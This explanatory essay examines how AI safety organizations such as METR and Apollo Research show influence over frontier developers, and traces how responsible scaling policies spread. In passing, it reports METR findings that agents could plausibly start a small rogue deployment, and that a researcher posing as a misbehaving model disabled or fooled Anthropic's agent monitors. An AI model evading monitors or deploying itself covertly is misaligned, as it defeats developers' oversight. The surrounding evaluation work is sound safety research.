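# What Developers' Adoption, Access and Contracts Show About the Influence of AI Safety Organizations

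## What dealings with AI developers do safety organizations offer as signs of influence?

An AI safety organization works to reduce the risks of AI from outside the companies that build it. Most are nonprofits. Many direct their work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Developers decide how to train a model, what to test it for and when to release it, so anyone who wants safer models has to influence those decisions, either directly or through governments and public opinion. When safety organizations report to donors, they often point to their dealings with developers, such as a developer adopting their idea, letting them test an unreleased model or paying for their advice.

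Donors look for such signs because they cannot directly observe whether an organization has lowered the chance of catastrophe. Suppose its work cuts the chance of an AI disaster over ten years from 2% to 1%. The ten years will most likely pass without a disaster with or without that work, so a safe decade would not show donors whether it helped. Nor would a disaster show that the work had failed, since a 1% chance remained. A malaria charity can compare villages that received mosquito nets with villages that did not, but donors to AI safety have no similar comparison. They therefore judge by intermediate events, which happen earlier, can be observed, and ought to make a safer outcome more likely.

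### METR and Apollo Research

Two organizations have had unusually close dealings with developers. One is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, 2023 was its first full year of operation, and that December it became a separate nonprofit and took its present name. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. It accepts free use of AI companies' models but no money from them. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments from donors over six months.

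Apollo Research started in May 2023 and now has staff in London and San Francisco. It studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo builds tests for scheming, runs them on developers' models and advises governments. *About Apollo*, Apollo Research's own history, reports that it ran evaluations "for all major labs" in 2025. Apollo was a nonprofit project until January 2026, when it moved into a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal form includes a social mission (Apollo Research, 2026).

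### Five signs

*Adoption* means a developer takes up an outside organization's method, policy idea or recommendation. METR's best-known case is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR set out the idea in a September 2023 post and now says on its website that many developers "have since adopted policies built on this idea".

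*Citation* requires less of the developer, which only has to name the organization or its work in a publication. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links to METR's reviews of the company's Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models.

*Pre-deployment access* is permission for an outsider to test a model before its public release. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 this way in 2024 and published its results alongside the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. A closer form of access spread in the autumn of 2026, called embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with access close to an employee's. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November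 2026) announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months inside OpenAI.

The terms of "embedded" access vary, though. Apollo described its access at OpenAI as "scoped". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, but objected that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

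*Paid work* is the sale of an organization's services to a developer. Apollo reported earning income in 2024 from commercial contracts with clients including governments and frontier AI companies.

*Staff moves* between safety organizations and developers can go in either direction. In its first annual report, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that it had lost some people it wanted to hire or keep to jobs in industry, because it could not match the pay or make firm offers fast enough. Apollo listed these losses among its difficulties and did not name the employers. Another organization might present the same departures as proof that developers want the people it trains.

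### How organizations present the signs to donors

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, opens with the Frontier Risk Report, METR's assessment of whether AI agents used inside AI developers could escape their owners' control. Before giving any findings, METR tells its donors that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies use them. It then credits its conclusions to "this unprecedented access".

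According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its access to internal models included their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. METR also told donors that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Access is worth valuing because it helped METR learn more, but the progress report contains no example of a decision that any of the four companies took because of what METR found.

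This emphasis predates 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August leads with the pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR called a big step forward in assessing whether a new model could cause a catastrophic loss of control. Part of the advance came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR's *Why donate?* page lists three examples of work that donations have produced. It introduces two by their results, which are that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months for six years, and that experienced programmers in a randomized trial overestimated how much AI helped them. It introduces the third, the Frontier Risk Report, by naming the four companies that took part, and gives no result.

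Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) took much the same approach two years earlier. Its summary begins with the o1 test and the press coverage that followed. It later lists expanded partnerships with the British government's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. It ends with an appeal for funding, as Apollo was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising.

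"Partnership" is a broad term in that list. Apollo explained that its work with AI companies included pre-deployment tests meant to inform their release strategy, joint development of evaluations, and advice on their safety frameworks. It named the company for only one of these services, the o1 test for OpenAI, and did not report that any company had changed its plans as a result. A donor could therefore count the partners but could not tell which of them, if any, had acted on Apollo's work.

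Funders use the same kind of evidence. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, invited proposals for better tests of AI capabilities, with typical grants of $0.2 million to $5 million. As a sign of progress from an earlier round of grants, it noted in the request that evaluators had already used several of the resulting benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in pre-deployment tests. Its examples were LAB-Bench for biology research, Cybench for cybersecurity, and METR's collections of tasks. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes had used them to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

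Evaluators were using these benchmarks, but Open Philanthropy, to its credit, warned in the same request that the available tests were not mature enough for governments and companies to rely on as heavily as they wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of five LAB-Bench categories, so that benchmark had little room left to measure stronger models. Cybench tested a precursor to the dangerous skill but did not directly test whether a model could find the rare software flaws that a serious attacker would want.

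### From an organization's work to lower risk

Several things have to happen before a safety organization's work makes a catastrophe less likely by way of a developer:

1. The organization does a piece of work, such as a test or a policy proposal.
2. The work leads to contact with a developer, whose staff read it, discuss it or open a model to its authors.
3. The developer makes a decision because of the work, for instance to delay a release or to repair a safeguard.
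4. The developer's practice changes, which means that its staff carry out the decision and keep to it later, when it costs them something.
5. The changed practice lowers the risk.

Any step in the chain can fail. If contact is certain and each of the three later steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, contact leads to lower risk one time in eight. The 50% figure is only an illustration, but a donor who treats contact as the result is in effect assuming that each later step is certain to follow.

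In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. This is about as close as contact with a developer gets, but it would lower risk only if Anthropic decided to close the holes, its engineers closed them and kept them closed through later software changes, and some model would otherwise have exploited them. METR had doubts about the last condition for the models of the day, because they would have had to do their planning in the open. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR told donors about the holes and this reservation in its progress report, but did not say what Anthropic did next.

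Pre-deployment access belongs at the contact stage because it gives an organization the chance to find something and tell the developer, who may then ignore it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes this point about Apollo's own line of work, warning that even embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

Paid work is also contact, and it shows that somebody at the developer thought the service worth its price. But buying a test or some advice doesn't show what the company will do with it. Staff moves create longer-lasting contact. A researcher who leaves a safety organization for a developer may be present when the company makes decisions, and may or may not bring the old employer's views along.

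Citations vary a good deal in what they show. Anthropic's link to METR's reviews shows that the reviews took place and that the company was content for people to know about them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) goes further by crediting Apollo as a partner in developing tests for scheming, which places Apollo's work inside the company's own research. Neither citation reaches the decision stage, because neither developer gives the outside work as its reason for doing something.

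Of the five signs, adoption comes closest to showing an effect on safety, because a company that publishes an RSP has made a decision that anyone can read. Publication doesn't show whether the company's staff then act differently, and none of the five signs directly shows whether anyone is safer as a result.

The chain also leaves out other routes. When it launched in 2023, Apollo Research argued that good ways to detect deception in AI models would give developers evidence about their own models, and would also help researchers improve their safety methods and show lawmakers and the public concrete failures. The benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded reached two developers' models through government institutes. An organization with few dealings to report may therefore still have influence, which a donor who counts only dealings will overlook.

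Even with a complete chain, a donor still has to ask whether the organization caused the developer's decision. The developer might have made the same decision without the organization, because its own staff wanted it or a regulator was about to require it. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done without the organization. Effectiveness is how much the new practice reduces risk, whoever caused its adoption. Either can easily occur without the other. An organization can persuade a developer to adopt a useless procedure, or be thanked for a valuable one that the developer would have adopted anyway.

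Outsiders may also be unable to check the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on some of the closest access any outside evaluator has had. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information, and METR disclosed that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but must take much of the case for its conclusions on trust.

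## When does a developer's choice count as evidence that an organization influenced it?

A developer's choice is evidence of an organization's influence only to the extent that the choice is more likely with that influence than without it. Suppose a safety organization urges a developer to test its models for some danger, and a year later the developer starts testing. If the developer would very probably have started anyway, the testing is only weak evidence that the organization influenced it.

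The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observer multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, which are the odds they gave the claim before seeing the evidence, to get the new odds.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before learning whether the developer adopted a practice, a donor thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the organization's work swayed the developer. If it did, the probability of adoption is 0.9, since something else could still get in the way. If it didn't, the probability is 0.6, because the developer has other reasons to adopt. Out of 100 such cases, the organization would sway the developer in 30, and 27 of those would end in adoption. It would not sway the developer in the other 70, but 42 of those would still end in adoption.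 Influence would therefore be present in 27 of 69 adoptions, so news of adoption should raise the donor's estimate from 0.3 to about 0.39.

Suppose instead that the practice delays every release by a month, and that a developer the organization had not influenced would adopt it with a probability of only 0.1. Those 70 cases now produce seven adoptions, so influence was present in 27 of 34 adoptions, or about 0.79. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 9. The delay matters here only because it makes adoption without the organization's influence less likely. If a law requires the practice despite the delay, the developer will probably adopt it with or without that influence, and adoption is again weak evidence of it.

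In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, Befani (2020) applied the same arithmetic to an organization that believes its report influenced another institution's strategy. Befani estimated how probable each of three findings would be with and without that influence. The last column shows how each finding would change a prior of 0.3.

| Finding | Probability with influence | Probability without influence | Likelihood ratio | 0.3 becomes |
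|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report and the strategy broadly agree | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| The organization had shared confidential drafts with the institution | 0.70 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 0.67 |
| The two documents contain a lot of identical text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.81 |

Many claims of adoption rest on broad agreement, which is the weakest of the three. Befani advises evaluators to test a narrower claim than "organization X influenced institution Y", such as that the institution used a particular report to write a particular section. She also warns that people who favor a claim tend to set the probability without influence too low, often because they forget about other sources. An organization judging its own record has a strong incentive to make this mistake. In the donor's case, setting that probability at 0.1 instead of 0.6 doubles the answer.

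### Rival explanations

Sometimes the developer had already planned the change or would soon have thought of it. People still argue about whether this was true of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. In the comments on his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Oliver Habryka, a critic of that work, replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help commercialize AI. They disagree partly about whether to consider what would have happened without Christiano alone or without everyone who shared his concerns.

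The organization and the developer may also have drawn on a common source, such as an earlier paper or the same circle of colleagues. Habryka wanted to know whether other companies had adopted RLHF independently, and excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. For the same reason, an organization should be cautious about counting two closely connected developers as two separate adoptions. Another organization may also have published a similar proposal, and anyone assessing influence then has to divide the credit between the two organizations.

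An organization can raise its success rate by giving advice that the developer is likely to accept, and sometimes the developer itself limits what advice it will consider. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. Anyone can download and modify this model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported incorporating nine. But OpenAI had decided to consider only advice that concerned better testing, related to catastrophic risk and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The success rate of nine out of 17 therefore measures how often OpenAI accepted fairly small requests.

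METR's case for influence on those small matters is stronger because some of the changes were specific. METR asked for training data that more closely resembled a biology test called ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a set of laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as having "High" capability. OpenAI said it had thresholds for biological and chemical risks but did not share them.

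A regulator or a competitor can also force a change, and the order of events is not always clear. Karnofsky (2026) observes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a requirement to have some kind of RSP is a substantial part of the most promising AI laws that have passed or come close. He worked with METR on the idea of RSPs in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. A developer that publishes its first RSP now may simply be obeying a law or preparing for one. But Karnofsky also thinks that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do, so an organization that persuaded the earliest adopters may have influenced the latest one through the law, even if nobody at that company read its work.

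Finally, developers choose their partners. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that outside evaluators need developers' permission to assess their models. A developer that already wants stricter tests will tend to invite an evaluator who recommends them, and the two will agree without either having influenced the other. Evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Outside reviewers who examined Google DeepMind's case that a model was incapable of scheming said publicly that the case had important gaps. But in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they also worried that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing such documents, and took care to keep theirs constructive.

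Rival explanations can be likely in combination even when each is fairly unlikely. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of adopting a practice on its own initiative, a 30% chance of doing so because of a regulator and a 20% chance because of a competitor, and that these are independent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39. The developer would then adopt the practice 61% of the time without help from a safety organization, which is close to the 0.6 in the earlier example that left the donor at 0.39.

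A donor also can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios for several signs, because the signs may not be independent. If adoption, a citation and early access were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a probability of 0.3 to 0.59. But a developer may do all three because it likes the organization, and then the citation and the access add little to the evidence from adoption.

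Political scientists face the same difficulty when they compare what a lobby group wanted with what a government did. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, notes that some of them rely on a large number of cases to cancel out rival explanations. There are too few frontier developers for that to work here.

### When nobody can see any adoption

A lack of known adoptions is only weak evidence that an organization has no influence, because outsiders seldom know for certain that a developer has not adopted a practice. If the donor did know this for certain, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would cut the prior of 0.3 to about 0.1. But if outsiders hear about only half of all adoptions, then hearing of none lowers the prior only to 0.25.

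Contracts are one reason they may hear so little. METR's review of gpt-oss-120b originally compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to discuss how the company had responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and reported that its conclusions had not changed. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve the post.

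Some influence is hard to see even without a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing the models. People who use the released models will never encounter those problems.

Dür describes other cases from lobbying. A group may have spent its effort preventing something worse, so that nothing appears to have changed. It may have shaped a proposal before it was published, or officials may have given way in advance to avoid a fight. When lobbying happens behind closed doors, Dür warns, "the absence of proof may be taken as proof of absence". But an organization that achieved nothing can offer the same explanations, so they justify a donor staying near 0.3 but not going above it.

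### Causing a change or bringing it forward

An organization that did influence a developer may only have made it act sooner than it otherwise would have. Suppose a safeguard removes 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk in each year it is in force, and we count only the next ten years. The organization that brought it about removed 1 percentage point of risk if the developer would never have adopted the safeguard otherwise, but only 0.05 points if the developer would have adopted it six months later anyway. These figures are again invented, and they assume that every year is equally dangerous. The safeguard could remove far more risk in six months that included the release of an unusually dangerous model.

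Even when an organization clearly caused a change, it is usually hard to know how much sooner the change happened as a result. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity, tested paint in Malawi and found high levels of lead. The country's Bureau of Standards then began to enforce a rule it had never enforced before, and its director of testing confirmed that LEEP's study was the reason. Few safety organizations have evidence that good. LEEP (2021) still had to assume how much later Malawi would have acted without the study, and it chose eight years, admitting, "This is a guess." On that assumption, the program gained a healthy year of life, or the equivalent in income, for every $14 spent. The cost would be $21 if LEEP had brought enforcement forward by four years, and $12 if by 12 years.

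Some policy victories last. In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff (2023) studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Passage raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, which means that many of the rejected policies were not adopted later. In local votes on preserving land, later measures made up for more of the early defeats. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (2023) found that places where a measure barely failed went on to pass about 0.28 more measures than places where one barely passed.

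Developers' policies are probably less durable than state laws, because a company can rewrite its policy when it wants to. In February 2026, less than three years after Anthropic adopted its first RSP, its third RSP dropped the implied commitment to pause development unilaterally if the company's safeguards fell short.

### Influence, effectiveness and value

A change that an organization caused can reduce the risk it was meant to reduce and still do more harm than good because of its drawbacks and side effects.

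Karnofsky judges the influence, effectiveness and value of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separately. He believes that without the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The gain was mainly in blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. So the policy influenced Anthropic and was effective against one kind of misuse, but he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort. The policy also led Anthropic to focus on preventing the theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected more mundane security fixes that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

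Influence can work against the aims of the person who has it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yet Alton's *The end is nigh* recounts that Sam Altman has called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, according to DT Next, and Thiel became their first funder. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, having less influence on both companies would have served his aims better.

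RLHF may be another example. Habryka argued that it made ChatGPT a commercial success, and that this success set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks, and thought that a simpler training method would have worked about as well as RLHF.

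RSPs have been similarly divisive from the start. The 2023 critique *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* expected the framework to be "negative by default", while Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, expected RSPs to make effective regulation easier to achieve. If the critique was right, METR gained influence and made the world slightly less safe each time it persuaded another developer to adopt an RSP.

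## How did responsible scaling policies pass from a nonprofit to AI developers?

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal for responsible scaling policies on September 26, 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this general kind. METR's influence on the earliest of them is well documented, but the case for its influence gets weaker with each later adopter, because governments had begun to ask for such policies too.

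### What METR proposed

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* describes an RSP as a statement of two things: what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or scaling up models until those protections improve. METR wanted every RSP to have five components:

- Limits: which signs of dangerous capabilities would make further scaling unsafe.
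- Protections: which current safeguards the developer needs to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the developer will promptly catch early warning signs.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and it cannot quickly improve its protections.
- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it keeps its commitments, lets outsiders check and criticize them, and avoids rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

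Such a policy centers on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to ensure that no user could get this help and no malicious actor could steal the model's weights. If it couldn't prevent users from getting the help, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would secure them as well as possible and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

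METR's other example was "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and deal with new obstacles. METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause for capabilities that could lead to human extinction.

METR hoped that the conditional form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought the worry premature. Development would continue unless dangerous capabilities appeared, and would then halt. This only works if the tests for those capabilities are accurate, and METR acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the warning signs without constant false alarms.

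METR's original proposal also included an exception for competition, because RSPs could increase the risk if cautious developers stopped while reckless ones continued. METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if it considered the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

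### Chronology

- In 2023, METR and Holden Karnofsky developed the idea. That July, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- On September 19, 2023, Anthropic published version 1.0 of its RSP.
- On September 26, 2023, METR published its post.
- On October 26, 2023, OpenAI described its plans for a Preparedness Framework in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies.
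- On December 18, 2023, OpenAI published the framework in a beta version.
- On May 17, 2024, Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework.
- On May 21, 2024, the British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. More companies joined later.
- On February 8, 2025, METR listed eight companies with published policies.
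- By December 2025, the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had grown to twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

METR had written that it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong RSP within "a few months". Less than three months later, OpenAI became the second developer to publish a policy, although critics disagreed about how strong it was.

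### Why Anthropic published before METR

Going by the dates alone, METR seems to have followed Anthropic. METR's post begins with a footnote that cites Anthropic's announcement, a press release from a California state senator, and remarks by Michelle Donelan, then the British science secretary, as earlier discussions of responsible scaling. From the dates and the footnote alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that METR had taken up an idea already popular with politicians and at least one company.

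In its announcement, however, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that "inspired our approach". In the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its post, METR thanked Christiano for much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing. Anthropic had evidently seen the idea before the public did, and it finished its policy a week before METR finished its explanation.

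This is good evidence of influence. Anthropic gave up some credit for originality by naming somebody else as the originator, so it would have been less likely to write this if it were untrue. Anthropic also said that it consulted Christiano and ARC Evals when developing the tests for one part of its policy, a limit on models that show early signs of being able to replicate themselves. The policy defined those signs as an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks. Befani recommends testing narrow claims like this one, which is easier to believe than a general claim that METR shaped Anthropic's thinking.

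It is less clear how much Anthropic would have done without METR. Anthropic also credited "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. Many of the safeguards it promised for its existing models overlapped with what it had promised the White House in July, and it had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks. The policy is built around AI Safety Levels, which are loosely modeled on the American rules for handling dangerous pathogens and do not appear in METR's post. Anthropic might well have published some kind of safety policy that year anyway, so METR's influence is easier to see in the policy's design than in the decision to have one.

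### Why later adoptions are weaker evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognizes other organizations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and links to METR's post, so somebody at the company knew METR's work and considered it relevant. But it doesn't thank METR for any help, and OpenAI presented the framework as another way of meeting its July commitments to safety, security and trust.

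The British government was pressing for something similar under the name "Responsible Capability Scaling". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed this and called for all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI's October update came a month after METR's post, but it was published for the British summit. Because the two influences came within a few weeks of each other, the dates don't help separate METR's from the government's.

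The evidence for Google DeepMind is somewhat better. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* thanks METR "for contributing their expertise on Responsible Capability Scaling", which suggests direct contact. A footnote lists four sources for the wider discussion: the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the company had two competitors' policies to copy. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) used the British government's name for the idea when they wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". Governments probably influenced the timing too, since Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework at the Seoul summit the following week.

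Three companies had chosen to adopt such policies before sixteen signed the Seoul commitments. Signatories agreed to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy any model that they couldn't keep below them. These commitments overlap heavily with METR's limits, protections, evaluation and response. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), countries at the summit also recognized that "autonomous replication and adaptation" could help an AI system evade human oversight. ARC Evals had used the same phrase in its 2023 post. The people who drafted the countries' statement probably got it from ARC Evals, directly or through others, but this doesn't show that METR persuaded any government to seek the commitments.

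Later adoption looks more like companies meeting a deadline than a nonprofit persuading them one by one. In November 2024, METR counted only three developers with detailed policies that covered the Seoul commitments. By February 8, 2025, its list had grown to eight. The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris two days later.

Even so, some companies that promised a policy did not publish one. METR's list from December 2025 names eight companies without a safety framework for managing severe risks. Six had published no safety framework, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Excluding the three companies that had policies before Seoul, nine of 17 (53%) had kept their promise. This share roughly indicates how often companies publish a policy after promising governments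 that they will. It is an imperfect estimate of what would have happened without METR, because METR offers to help developers that are exploring such policies and may have helped some of the nine.

### What the first three developers kept

All three early adopters kept METR's basic structure, but they differed in how firmly they committed themselves to it.

| METR's component | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
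|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Kept for the next level of danger; higher levels to be defined later | Kept: four risk categories, each with four levels | Kept: seven capability levels in four areas |
| Protections | Kept: specific security and release requirements for the next level | Weakened: mostly examples of what safeguards "might" involve | Weakened: a menu of safeguards, not yet matched to capabilities |
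| Evaluation | Kept: after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Kept: continual, including after every twofold rise | Weakened: "aiming" for every sixfold rise and every three months |
| Response | Kept: pause training if security measures are not ready | Kept, but company leaders judge whether safeguards have lowered the risk enough | Weakened: pause, or "implement additional protocols" |
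| Accountability | Partly kept: internal oversight and published results, but no promised outside audit | Partly kept: outside audits, at times the company chooses | Mostly left for later |
| Exception if rivals race ahead | Narrowed to extreme emergencies | Left out | Left out |

Anthropic built a safety margin into its testing schedule. Its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute away from real danger. Effective compute measures the resources that go into a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind adopted the same three-month interval and also used a factor of six. METR's post contains no such figures, so Google DeepMind may well have taken them from Anthropic, whose policy it cites. In that case, METR influenced Google DeepMind partly through a rival developer and should share the credit with Anthropic.

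Anthropic stayed closest to the proposal. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it appointed a staff member to report to its board every quarter on how well it was keeping its commitments. It also narrowed METR's exception for competition, which had allowed a developer to continue because of the risk from any competitor. Anthropic imagined loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state's reckless scaling threatened imminent global catastrophe and AI could help with the defense. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

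OpenAI's rules depend on what it calls post-mitigation risk, the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. It could release a model only if this risk was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. A model with "critical" abilities could therefore proceed if OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough. The company's leaders would make that decision, with or without its safety advisory group, although the board could overrule them. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* welcomed the structure but considered the thresholds "way too high". It argued that a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category.

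Google DeepMind's first version largely lacked the "then" half of the if-then commitment. It described five levels of security and four levels of safeguards for released models, but DeepMind put off deciding which levels each dangerous capability would require. DeepMind also said only that it would "explore" how to involve independent outsiders. Another critique was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

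METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three developers' policies and found eight shared themes, such as securing model weights, testing at set times and conditions for halting development. By then Anthropic had replaced the first version of its policy with a second. The shared themes are good evidence that the developers took up the same subjects, but weak evidence that they accepted the same obligations. The theme of halting, for example, includes both a promise to pause and Google DeepMind's promise to pause or do something else. On accountability, METR reported only "intentions to explore" mechanisms such as oversight by boards or third parties.

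The larger group of adopters had similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. The median score was about 18%, while a company that combined the best practices already in use would have scored 54%. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done it. A donor who hears that twelve companies adopted METR's idea therefore still needs to know how much of it each one adopted.

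### When the law requires a policy

METR expected voluntary policies to give governments tested practices and experienced people to draw on, and never meant them to replace regulation. Several governments have since included such policies in their rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

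Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework and share it with the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

Once such a rule applies, a new policy is very weak evidence of METR's influence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer subject to the law would publish a framework with a probability of 0.98 if METR had influenced it and 0.95 if METR had not. A donor who initially put the probability of METR's influence at 0.3 would raise it only to about 0.31. In the earlier example of a costly practice that few companies would adopt unprompted, the same donor raised it to 0.79. Anthropic's 2023 policy is closer to that earlier example, while a company's first framework in 2027 will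 be closer to the legally required one.

Similar wording also becomes harder to interpret. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy. METR based it primarily on the EU's Code of Practice and secondarily on its own study of common elements. A company whose framework closely resembles the template may therefore have copied METR or followed the Code. Only language that appears in the template but not in the Code could distinguish the two.

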